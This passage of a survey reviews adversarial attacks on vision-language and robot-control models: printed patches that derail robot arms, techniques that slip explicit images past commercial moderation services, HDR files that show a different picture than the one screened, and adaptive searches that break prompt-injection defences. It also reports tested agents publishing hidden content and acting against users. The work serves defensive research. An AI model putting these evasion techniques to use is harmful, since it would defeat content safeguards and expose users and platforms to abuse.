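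To make one, the attacker takes many camera images from recorded tasks and has software paste the pattern into each at a random position, rotation and tilt. The software then adjusts the pattern to do the most damage on average. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, express the aim in roughly this way:

choose *p* to maximise E[*J*(*x* ⊕ *T*(*p*))], subject to area(*p*) < ρ

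Here *p* is the pattern, *x* is a camera image and *T* is a random change of placement. The symbol ⊕ means pasting the changed pattern into the image, *J* measures how much worse the robot behaves, and E is the average over all images and placements. The limit ρ keeps the patch small. An attacker can average over changes in lighting in the same way. Without this averaging, the software would tend to find a pattern that works in one exact spot and fails when moved slightly.

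Researchers have also studied hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. A patch, by contrast, works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

### Three patch studies compared

Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the target model, only to the weights of another one. They therefore built their patch to disturb the visual vectors that the two models share, and to draw the target's attention away from the objects it needs. A simple linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in a target model's visual vectors from those of the model whose weights they used.

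In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who has partial access to the target model's internals but can watch only the start of a task. Their patch shifts the model's focus away from the object named in the instruction and makes the arm turn more sharply. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), the attacker may need no access to the model's weights, only the ability to submit images and see the resulting movements. An image generator keeps the patch looking like an ordinary picture.

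All three groups used LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects. The table shows the share of tasks the robot completed.

| Study | Attacker's access | Model attacked | No patch | With patch | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Weights of another model | OpenVLA-OFT, a close relative of that model | 98.3% | 5.8% | Failed all 9 attempts |
| Lu and colleagues | Weights of another model | π0, a different design | 92.0% | 86.0% | No separate figure |
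| Wang and colleagues | Partial access to the target | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 19.0% | 72% to 12%; 58% to 8% |
| Han and colleagues | Queries to the target | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 14.0% | Demonstration without a rate |
| Han and colleagues | Queries to the target | π0-FAST | 85.5% | 0.0% | No separate figure |

Wang and colleagues don't give a simulator figure for OpenVLA without a patch, so the 76.5% comes from the other two groups' results for the same model.

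Some of Lu's and Han's results are labelled "physical" because the patches were made with a model trained on data from real robots, but the tests still took place in the simulator. These patches were weaker than those without the label. OpenVLA-OFT completed 40.3% of tasks with Lu's "physical" patch, compared with 5.8% otherwise, and OpenVLA completed 20.7% with Han's query-based one, compared with 14.0%.

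The best evidence from a physical robot arm comes from Wang's experiment, in which a printed patch 18 centimetres square was fixed in the workspace, roughly facing an overhead camera. The arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, its success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy between bowls. The arm often failed even without the patch, but drops of 50 and 60 percentage points are far too large to be due to chance.

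In Lu's test, a real arm attempted three tasks three times each with patches in different positions, and it failed all nine attempts. With so few attempts, the true failure rate could still be as low as about 72%. Han and colleagues tested a Franka arm as it put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze when someone placed the patch in view, resumed when they took it away, and froze again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the freeze, but it doesn't show how often the patch would work.

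Any new object in view can distract a robot, but only Han and colleagues measured this effect with an ordinary picture. The picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5% and π0-FAST's from 14.5% to 20.8%. Their query-based patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 86.0%. Most of that increase comes from the patch's pattern, but a harmless picture would have caused about 16 percentage points of it. Wang's test on a real arm had no such control, so an ordinary print might also account for some of the drop there, though probably not most of it.

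### Filters and retraining

Wang and colleagues tried two simple defences in the simulator, compressing each camera image and blurring it. The average failure rate was 81.0% with no defence, 79.2% with compression and 80.2% with blur. A patch's large, bold features survive both, unlike the faint pixel changes that compression removed in Chang's tests.

In October 2025, Xu, Koh and colleagues published *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, which presents a patch attack and a defence. They train the model's visual encoder further so that it produces similar vectors for the same image with and without a patch. If the patch barely affects the encoder's output, the parts of the model that choose movements don't have to change. In their LIBERO tests, this reduced the damage from their own patches.

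Training only the encoder avoids some of the problems that lead Lu and colleagues to call adversarial training of a whole VLA model impractical. They say that training the whole model this way would need huge amounts of data and computing power and could make the robot worse at its job. But the encoder learns from patches its developers generate, and an attacker can make a different kind. None of the three studies in the table tested its patches against this defence, so the defence's effectiveness against newer attacks is unknown.

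### Would an attacker bother?

A sceptic could object that these patches are brittle and that anyone close enough to put one up could more simply cover the lens or leave a box in the robot's way. Most of the experiments also count an unfinished task as a success for the attacker, and covering the lens would also leave the task unfinished.

Lu's transferable patches are the main evidence against the claim that patch attacks are brittle. The attacker did not need the target's weights, and one pattern worked across many tasks and positions. If a manufacturer builds its robot on a public model, an attacker can prepare a patch at home and use it on every machine of that type. A patch can also be harder to notice than a covered lens, which software can detect easily. Han's attack lets an attacker target a particular movement, such as driving the arm forward, which may be more dangerous than blocking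 the robot's camera.

Patches are much less effective against a model whose design differs from that of the model used to make them. Lu's patch cut π0's success rate by only six percentage points. In Han and colleagues' test on π0-FAST, the same method caused failures in 26.0% of tasks, compared with 20.8% for an ordinary picture. Larger patches also do more damage. In Lu's tests of patches made with the real-robot model, OpenVLA-OFT completed 79.8% of tasks when the patch filled 3% of the image, but only 20.8% when it filled 10%.

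Han's query-based attack avoids the transfer problem but needs long access to the target model. By default, it used about 205,000 queries to make one patch. In one set of tests, the failure rate was 49% with about 13,000 queries and 100% with the full number. A stranger in a warehouse couldn't do this unnoticed, but someone who owned the same robot, or had a copy of its software, could do it privately.

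The sceptic is therefore mostly right about robots whose models are private and unlike any public one, but mostly wrong about robots built on public models. False signs are a more immediate concern for robots that use a general-purpose VLM, because an attacker can develop the wording on a commercial service and then needs only a printer to make the sign. These signs also fail when seen from a distance or from the side, and the physical tests all used older models. A forged road sign could mislead human drivers too, but a driver who saw people on the crossing would be unlikely to take a sign as proof that it was safe to go.

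## Attacks on the screening of user-submitted content

An attacker needs only a file to mislead an upload filter, whereas misleading a robot requires printing a sign and hoping that the camera catches it at the right angle. Platforms screen uploads because they expect some users to break the rules, so the likely attacker is the person who supplies the input. After a refusal, that person often has to do no more than open a new account to try again, and the refusal gives a clue about what to change. The filter's decision also takes effect at once, usually before anyone else has seen the picture.

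### Why an attacker might want either mistake

A screening model can pass harmful content (a false negative) or block harmless content (a false positive). Spammers, harassers and sellers of illegal goods want false negatives. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company could use false positives against a competitor. The company posts doctored photographs of pets and landscapes online, and when people download them and use them on the competitor's image service, the service refuses their requests. After enough false alarms, customers may leave or turn off the filter, which would also let harmful content through.

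Someone could also hurt a political campaign by circulating a copy of its poster modified so that filters block it. *Protecting against Malicious Image Editing via False Moderation* (2026) proposes using false alarms to protect people, by making editing tools refuse to alter their photographs.

### Noise, blur and changed colours

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial screening services in July 2026 with seven changes that ordinary image software can make, including blur, random noise and altered colours. None of the changes requires knowledge of the service. The main comparison used 1,000 pornographic images. For each service, the researchers kept only the images it flagged in their original form, then counted how many of these it passed once they were altered.

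Enough noise or blur will get any picture past a filter by destroying it, so the researchers limited the distortion. They used the most distorted version of each picture that still scored at least 0.6 on a standard measure of similarity, on which identical pictures score 1.

| Service | Originals flagged, of 1,000 | Passed after the most effective colour change | Passed after one kind of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
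| Amazon Rekognition | 962 | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | 985 | 6.3% | 31.7% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 912 | 8.1% | 30.4% |

A score of 0.6 allows plainly visible damage, though people could often still tell what the picture showed. A lenient threshold can't explain Amazon's 44%, because the researchers counted a picture as passed only if the service returned no warning labels. The other two colour changes worked less than 5% of the time on every service.

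The researchers then tested OpenAI's service on other material. The most effective colour change got 34.7% of 704 sexual, violent and self-harm images past the filter, and self-harm images were the easiest to get through. It also worked on 21.5% of 1,337 flagged memes from a collection about hate speech, but this figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI's documentation says the service detects hate only in text. The memes had presumably triggered some other category, perhaps by a narrow margin, which would make the decision easier to reverse.

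Attacks succeed far more often when the uploader can retry. When the researchers tried noise at every strength in their range, with no limit on damage to the image, practically all of the 912 pornographic images got past OpenAI's service at some strength. Blur worked on 86% to 89%. Some of those pictures must have been badly degraded, but an uploader can choose the clearest version that passes. OpenAI's service is free, which makes it attractive to small platforms but also lets uploaders test pictures privately, so the platform never learns of the failed attempts.

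### Calculated changes

An uploader with more skill can calculate pixel changes that alter how a model interprets an image, with less visible damage than noise or blur. In the moderation tests from their work on authority laundering, Zhang and colleagues started with ten explicit images that two commercial detectors, NSFW Check and Nyckel, had flagged with more than 98% confidence on average. They made ten altered versions of each image, with encodings that resembled those of five dolls and five teddy bears. Both detectors labelled all 100 altered images neutral, with average confidence of 92% and 91%.

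Three image generators refused to make cartoon versions of the ten originals but accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered images, depending on the generator and the toy. The researchers confirmed by hand that the cartoons were still explicit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the generators accept or refuse a request based on the picture's encoding, which the attack changes, while the part that draws the new picture uses the visible content, which stays nearly the same.

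Rules that apply only to some people are especially easy to evade by altering a picture's encoding, because the attacker only has to change who the model identifies in the picture. Grok's image generator refused to remove clothing from AI-generated pictures of women but accepted the same request for men. After the researchers altered the women's pictures so that their encodings matched those of men's pictures, it accepted 81% of the requests. Gemini's generator refused to edit photographs of public figures, but accepted 86% of them after they were altered to match the encodings of invented faces. In some of those cases, the output only resembled the public figure.

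All of these totals come from combining ten original pictures with ten targets, so they are better evidence of the method's reliability on those pictures than of how well it would work on an arbitrary upload.

### One file that shows two pictures

*A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack in which the screening model correctly identifies the picture it receives. Many phones now save photographs in a format for high-dynamic-range (HDR) screens, which can display a wider range of brightness. The file contains an ordinary picture and a map that tells an HDR screen how much to brighten or darken each point. Older software ignores the map and shows the ordinary picture. Both versions normally show the same scene, but an attacker can design the map so that a harmless picture becomes a completely different one on an HDR screen.

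Shen and colleagues chose 100 sexual images that all six commercial screening services they tested flagged when the images were shown openly. When each image was hidden in the HDR version of a harmless picture, none of the services flagged any of them. Nine VLMs, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also missed all 100. The models correctly described the only picture they received, so better perception would not have helped. An older attack based on transparency still got past five of the six services but only one of the nine VLMs.

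The researchers also asked five agents to prepare newsletters, catalogues and similar material using only pictures suitable for a general audience. Four published the hidden image in at least 98% of cases. The fifth, DeepSeek Harness, did so in 32%, because it repeatedly rechecked the pictures and inspected the files' metadata. It averaged 7.8 minutes per task, compared with about one minute for the others. When the same kind of file in effect showed the user and the agent different pictures, for example of an email address, all five agents acted against the user's wishes at least 95% of the time.

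The attack fails if the platform discards the map or the viewer has an ordinary screen. Still, ten volunteers with HDR devices noticed nothing odd about the pictures, and a major social media platform confirmed the flaw and rated it as high severity. Shen and colleagues propose comparing the two versions of each upload. Their check caught all 600 test attacks and wrongly flagged one of 134 ordinary phone photographs. They managed to hide small text changes from the check in only one of 100 attempts. A simpler defence is to remove the map from every upload, but this would make honest users' photographs look duller.

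### Making harmless pictures look unsafe

Shi and colleagues tested the opposite failure on four openly available guard models, which screen requests before another model answers them. Their attacker has the guard's weights but doesn't know what a user will ask about the picture. They therefore shifted each picture's encoding towards a wide range of unsafe images instead of a single one, so that the guard would flag the picture whatever the user asked.

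The guards wrongly blocked 76% to 86% of realistic requests involving the altered pictures, and 70% to 81% when the limit on pixel changes was halved. An attacker could also make two of the guards report a chosen category, such as violent crime or sexual content, in 77% to 81% of attempts. A user could have an account suspended over a harmless photograph. Compressing or blurring the pictures first reduced one guard's error rate from 78% to between 61% and 71%.

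Pictures built to cause false alarms in one guard worked less than 4% of the time on another. Shi and colleagues point out that this would suit a company that wants to disrupt a competitor's filter without affecting its own. The low transfer rate is also somewhat reassuring for services whose weights are secret. However, each of these pictures was built on a single guard, whereas Zhang and colleagues built theirs on several encoders at once, which makes transfer far more likely. The low rate may therefore reflect the method more than any special difficulty in causing false alarms.

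The guards flagged at most 0.4% of requests with the unaltered pictures. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) explains that this rate is low by design, because Shi and colleagues had selected pictures that a guard had classified as safe and replaced any request that set off an alarm. The rate therefore doesn't show that false alarms are rare without an attacker.

### Revising after each rejection

Most of these tests apply a fixed set of changes and count how many succeed, but a determined user would use each refusal to improve the next attempt. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of revising text in this way. It collected 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms that had escaped moderation until users reported them. The posts included spam, abuse, pornography, gambling and hidden advertising.

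One language model rewrote groups of similar posts, and the moderator under test judged the results. Another check estimated whether a reader would still recognise the harmful meaning, since a rewrite that has become harmless is not a successful attack. The software then revised its approach and kept the new one only if it scored better. After 12 rounds, seven leading models missed an average of 80.3% of the rewritten posts, compared with 38.4% of the originals. On a fixed test, GPT-5.5 would catch 68% of the posts, but by the last round 73% got past it with their meaning intact. Much of the increase came in the early rounds.

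Training on past examples did little to reduce failures. Jian and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform. One model's failure rate after 12 rounds fell by three percentage points, and the other two got slightly worse.

The simulated attacker had an advantage over most users because it received the moderator's written reasons for each decision. Success also depended on the attacker's skill. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main rewriting model had a success rate of 73.0%, while a smaller one reached only 39.9%, barely above the 37.1% of original posts that Gemini missed without any rewriting. However, the true success rates may be higher, because human reviewers found harm in many rewrites that the automatic check had dismissed as having lost their meaning. The reason for the increase also applies to images, as the refined images that Chen and colleagues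 used against agents showed, although the exact figures do not.

### Training for evasion from the start

*Yuvion VL* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that Alibaba trained specifically to screen content that people have tried to disguise. The training data include prohibited text in tiny letters or watermarks, distorted logos, partly covered objects and offensive pictures presented as news or art. When a model fails on a test or in use, the developers generate more examples of the same kind. They also train the models on groups of similar-looking pictures that require different verdicts, choosing pictures that the models tend to confuse.

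The standard version of the larger model averaged 76.9 on 12 public and Alibaba-built tests, compared with 65.7 for the model it was based on, 70.1 for GPT-5.4 and 71.4 for Qwen3.5-Plus. On 21 internal tests, it averaged 82.8, compared with 75.9 for GPT-5.4. The specialised training lowered its score on general tasks by 2.6 points.

These are the developers' own results, and Alibaba also built many of the tests. Some of the scores behind the averages are odd. The model scored 100 on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests, but a model could do very well on it by flagging everything. On ProGuard, another safety test, it scored 67.5, down from its predecessor's 84.7, although the version trained to reason scored 95.4. On EVADE-Bench, which focuses on disguised content in online shopping, the standard version scored 53.1 and the reasoning version 58.9. Both beat the model they were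 based on, but neither score suggests that the problem of disguised content is close to solved.

All of these test sets are fixed. The same team built Yuvion VL and EvoHarmBench, but none of the 13 systems in EvoHarmBench's published results is a Yuvion model. Training on known disguises probably makes a filter harder to fool, but researchers don't yet know how much of that gain would remain against an uploader who revises the content after each refusal.

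### Thresholds, appeals and human review

Screening services often return a score or a likelihood, and the operator decides how high it must be before the platform blocks a picture. A lower threshold catches more harmful pictures but also removes more harmless ones, such as medical photographs, paintings of nudes and war news photographs. Neither Alecci and colleagues nor Jian and colleagues can show where to set the threshold, because they measured only harmful content that got through, so a filter that blocked every upload would have a perfect score in both studies.

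Stricter settings should help when noise or a colour change leaves a picture just below the threshold. They would do little against Zhang and colleagues' images, which the detectors rated as neutral with more than 90% confidence on average. To catch those, an operator would have to block pictures that the detector rates as almost certainly harmless. No threshold would catch the two-picture files as long as the model receives only the harmless version. Stricter settings also make it easier for an attacker to get harmless pictures blocked, since a smaller change pushes them over the threshold.

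Appeals can correct wrongful removals if a person reviews them, because a person will see the doctored landscapes as ordinary landscapes. Sending an appeal back to the same model would probably produce the same verdict, and even a successful appeal may come too late for a news photograph. Appeals also don't help with harmful pictures that the model fails to flag.

Alecci and colleagues recommend combining several signals and sending uncertain or high-risk cases to further automated checks or human reviewers. But uncertainty doesn't reliably reveal deliberate attacks, because a successful attack can leave the model very confident. Reviewers would also need to see user reports, a random sample of approved uploads, and accounts that keep sending slightly different versions of a rejected image.

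*Making MLLMs Blind* (2026) presents 1,700 images whose harmful content people can read but automated moderators fail to read or interpret. In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hid harmful words in scenes, for example by arranging people and picnic mats into letters. Four volunteers who knew to look for words found about 96% of the words in scenes of this kind, while the best of 12 models, now mostly superseded, found 2.1%. But 114 people who had no such warning recognised these posts as harmful in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of their judgements. Reviewers therefore need to know which tricks are in use and to see what the audience sees. A reviewer who opened one of Shen and colleagues' files on an ordinary office monitor would see a harmless picture and dismiss the complaint.

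## What robustness means, how it is measured and how far training provides it

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving correctly on inputs chosen by an adversary. A single score can't express it, because a filter that catches 90% of the hostile uploads in a test may catch far fewer once uploaders learn what it misses. Anyone claiming that a system is robust has to state which inputs the adversary may choose, as well as the adversary's goal, access to the system and number of attempts.

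The claim that an invoice parser is robust is too vague to test. A testable claim could be that a sender can make the parser report a wrong total on at most 1% of invoices, even with the model's weights, 100 attempts per invoice, and the ability to change every pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. A parser that meets this standard might still fail against someone with no technical skill who types an extra line on the page.

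Suppose *S*(*x*) is the set of inputs that an adversary could make from an original input *x*, and correct(*x*) is 1 if the system behaves correctly on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

accuracy = average over *x* of correct(*x*)

robust accuracy = average over *x* of the lowest correct(*x*′) for any *x*′ in *S*(*x*)

An input *x* counts as a failure if even one alteration to it is harmful. Researchers cannot check every alteration, so they run an attack and count the inputs for which it finds no harmful alteration. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack might find harmful alterations that the first one missed.

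A model can be much less accurate on attacked images than on the originals. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested the open VLM LLaVA on questions about everyday photographs. It scored 75.5% on the original photographs and 0% under their strongest attack, which changed no pixel value by more than 8 levels.

A model can tolerate blur or noise without resisting deliberate changes, as the early tests on handwritten digits showed. Resistance to one kind of deliberate change may not extend to another either. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested versions of CLIP, an image encoder used in many VLMs, that had been trained to resist small pixel changes. On photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, these versions identified only 31.6% of the objects correctly, fewer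 than ordinary CLIP did.

### Certified robustness

A certified guarantee of robustness is a mathematical proof that no input in a stated set will change a system's answer, which a failed attack can't show. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, is one way to obtain such a guarantee for an image classifier.

Software makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. An attacker who alters the picture slightly also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds still largely overlap. The share of copies with a given label therefore can't change much, however cleverly the attacker chose the alteration. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share *p* of the copies receive the winning label, where *p* is more than half, the answer stays the same for every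 alteration smaller than

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

Suppose σ is 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and *p* is 99%. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so *R* is about 0.58. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each value by 8/255, a common limit in attacks on VLMs, gives an alteration of size 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. This is about 21 times the certified radius. An alteration of size 0.58, spread evenly over the picture, changes each value by less than 0.5/255.

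Designers can widen the radius by adding more noise, but the classifier then has to recognise noisier pictures, and the small print on an invoice would soon become unreadable. The method also has to run the classifier many times per picture, often thousands. Because the software estimates *p* from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The guarantee also shows only that the label won't change, so the label may still be wrong.

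The largest gap is that the guarantee covers only changes of size up to *R* and models that choose from a fixed list of labels. A sticker or a printed instruction changes a picture by far more than *R*, and an agent writes open-ended text.

### What a success rate means in use

Without a guarantee, operators have to rely on measured rates, which are easy to misread. As an invented example, suppose each attempt to mislead an agent has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is

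1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

To keep that chance down to 5%, the operator would need a success rate of about 0.26% per attempt.

Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can misstate the risk. If some tasks are easy to attack and others almost impossible, as Claude Opus 4.6's results suggested, repeating an attack helps an attacker less than the formula predicts. But the formula can also understate the risk if the attacker learns from each refusal.

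The attacker may also make the failed attempts in private. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a model that resisted 95% of attempts would not be safe from someone who can do this.

In a second invented example, a filter screens 100,000 documents, of which 1% are hostile. It catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
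| Harmless | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |

The filter classifies 98.9% of the documents correctly, yet more than half of its alarms are false. If only 0.1% of the documents were hostile, it would raise 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. Staff who keep checking false alarms may stop looking carefully.

These are expected numbers, and the counts on a particular day could be very different because errors tend to cluster. If one sender finds a file that passes the filter and submits it 1,000 times, the filter catches none of them. If a regular supplier's invoice template triggers a false alarm, it will probably do so every month.

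### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence or refined against its responses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks on 12 published defences for text-based language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they used fixed collections of attacks or automated methods that took no account of the defence.

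Some of the defences added instructions to the prompt, and others trained the model on examples of attacks. Others placed a separate filter around the model or relied on a test that the attacker supposedly didn't know about.

Each attack proposed a text, submitted it to the defended system, scored the result and used the best attempts to write new ones. In the search version, one language model suggested wordings and another rated the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. Another version used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model to defeat a particular defence. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

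Much of the testing used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while the material it reads contains hidden instructions from an outsider. The table compares the search with AgentDojo's standard attack, which is the same for every defence. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, standard | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed by Gemini |
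|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Marking text by source (Spotlighting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Filter: Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| Filter: PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Filter: PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Filter: Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
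| Second run with a dummy task (MELON) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The GPT-5 Mini results are the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead. Even with no defence, the model resisted every standard attack, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. The Protect AI figures are not quite comparable with the others because they exclude tasks in which the filter happened to remove the secret the attacker wanted.

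Two of the filters also cut the share of tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, presumably in large part because of false alarms. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks, although it should have if the filters made their mistakes independently.

An attacker who knows how the MELON defence works can bypass it more often. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search for attack text succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works. With that information, the search produced text that took effect only during the user's real task, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

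Of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attacked, the contestants broke all and the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds took part and one success counted for the whole group. Among contestants who tried every scenario, the best broke 75%. Most submissions failed, and on one task only 0.2% of those sent to GPT-5 Mini succeeded, but the group made enough attempts to succeed anyway.

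The results support Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that none of the 12 defences is robust, but their claim that prompting defences offer no improvement is too strong. Marking text by source lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a bigger drop than chance would easily produce in 80 scenarios.

The conditions also favoured the search, which could query the defended system hundreds of times and had access to a filter's confidence score. An outsider who attacks a company by email gets no such feedback, though they may be able to buy the same product and test attacks on it.

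Chen and colleagues tried seven defences against doctored pages, but by this standard their tests were only preliminary. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that commit to a plan before reading any outside text. This design limits what a misled model can do instead of making the model harder to mislead.

### Training the vision encoder

Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for classifiers, teaches a model to answer correctly despite an attack. For a VLM, Malik and colleagues write the aim in roughly this way:

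choose θ to minimise E[max *L*(θ; *x* + δ, *q*, *y*)], with the maximum taken over all δ where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for a picture, *q* for a question and *y* for the correct answer. *L* measures how badly the model predicts that answer, and E is the average over the training examples. At each step, the software searches for the alteration δ that increases *L* the most within the limit ε, then adjusts the weights to reduce *L*. The attacks change as the model improves, unlike those in a fixed training set. Nasr and colleagues regard this as the only form of adversarial training that has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in training.

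Malik and colleagues fitted LLaVA with several encoders and attacked each version using its own weights, changing pixel values by at most 8 levels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, both averaged over four question-answering tests and for TextVQA, the test that requires reading text in pictures.

| Encoder | Four tests, original | Four tests, attacked | TextVQA, original | TextVQA, attacked |
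|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6 | 0 | 42.9 | 0 |
| CLIP with later adversarial fine-tuning (FARE) | 48.5 | 14.2 | 31.0 | 5.7 |
| Encoder trained on altered pictures from the start | 51.9 | 25.9 | 39.0 | 16.4 |

Fine-tuning reduced the model's accuracy at reading text, the ability document processing needs most, by more than a quarter. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) had also found that brief fine-tuning causes large losses on unaltered pictures. Training from the start on altered pictures from a huge collection of captioned web images gave better results on both counts. A larger encoder trained this way scored 42.3% on TextVQA, almost as much as ordinary CLIP, but an attack still reduced its score to 17.8%.

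Malik and colleagues then also trained the language model and its connection to the encoder on altered pictures. This raised average accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered accuracy on original pictures from 51.9% to 49.4%. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, the same training lowered accuracy on original pictures from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under attack stayed at zero. A language model apparently can't make up for an encoder that is so vulnerable to attack.

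These attacks were adaptive in that the attacker calculated them against each trained model, but they used only small pixel changes on an old model with 7 billion parameters. The results don't cover written instructions, and Jia and colleagues' findings suggest that this kind of training may even make misleading labels more effective. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) still describes gaining robustness without losing ordinary accuracy as an open problem.

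Adding random noise to each picture before the model receives it takes much less computation than training the model to resist attacks. In Malik and colleagues' tests, the noise made LLaVA with ordinary CLIP nearly as robust as the specially trained versions, even when the attacker allowed for it by averaging over many noisy copies. But the researchers acknowledge that the protection doesn't hold against a fully informed adaptive attacker.

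### Training a model to rank instructions

A more robust encoder doesn't stop a model from obeying an instruction it has read correctly. To prevent this, developers train models to prioritize some sources over others. A typical training example contains a user's request and a document with a conflicting instruction. In preference training, the developer also supplies two answers, one that follows the user and one that follows the document, and adjusts the weights to make the first more likely and the second less likely.

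Nasr and colleagues tested two text models trained to resist injected instructions, MetaSecAlign and StruQ. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search used by Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. Against StruQ, an attack using reinforcement learning succeeded in every case. The successful injections often imitated system instructions, which fits the earlier finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that a passage's style can outweigh its role tags.

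The training did make attacks slower. Successful searches typically took 37 queries on MetaSecAlign, compared with 14 on the Llama model it was built from. That could discourage a casual attacker but not one who has automated the process.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests a related approach, training models to ignore irrelevant context. Its method resisted an attacker trained on the defended model better than an older version of the approach did. However, the tests used single text requests, not agents.

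For images, *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used preference training on Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open VLM. The training reduced the share of attacks in which the model carried out an instruction in a picture from 25.1% to 2.3%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell, from 49.6% to 40.7%. The test used a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show whether this training would resist other attacks any better than MetaSecAlign's.

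### Steering a model away from injected instructions

Lu and colleagues included this training only as a comparison for their own defence, ARGUS, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. They presented ARGUS at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2026. They recorded the model's internal vectors as it processed answers that followed the user's instruction and answers that followed an injected one. A simple linear classifier separated the two almost perfectly, so they used it to steer the model towards following the user's instruction.

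If *a* is an internal vector, and *w* and *b* are the classifier's weights and offset, a positive value of *w*·*a* + *b* means that the model is following the attacker. After the first token of the answer, ARGUS replaces *a* with *a* − α*w*, where

α = max(0, (*w*·*a* + *b* + τ) / ‖*w*‖²)

The push is the smallest one that moves the vector a safety margin τ past the boundary, and it is zero if the vector is already that far past. A push can also make the model's answers worse, so Lu and colleagues searched for a direction that worsened them only slightly. A detector turns the steering on only when a picture seems to contain an instruction. A final check replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still appears to be following the attacker's instruction.

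With ARGUS, Qwen2-VL-7B carried out the attacker's instruction in 0.1% of tests, down from 25.1%. It answered the user's question correctly on 46.3% of attacked pictures, up from 30.9%, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at 49.6%. The defence added about three milliseconds per picture. Without the final check, 4.3% of the attacks succeeded, so the 0.1% rate depends partly on withholding answers.

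The test was easy in some respects. Each attack was a block of black text on a white background beside the picture, containing the same opening phrase and a request to print ten random characters. The detector recognised these attacks with 100% accuracy, but it might do much worse on invoices and contracts, which consist mostly of black text on white. If the detector missed an attack, the steering would never start.

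Lu and colleagues argue that an attacker without the model's weights would find ARGUS hard to bypass, but they report no attack designed to bypass it. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues broke most of its targets without using model weights.

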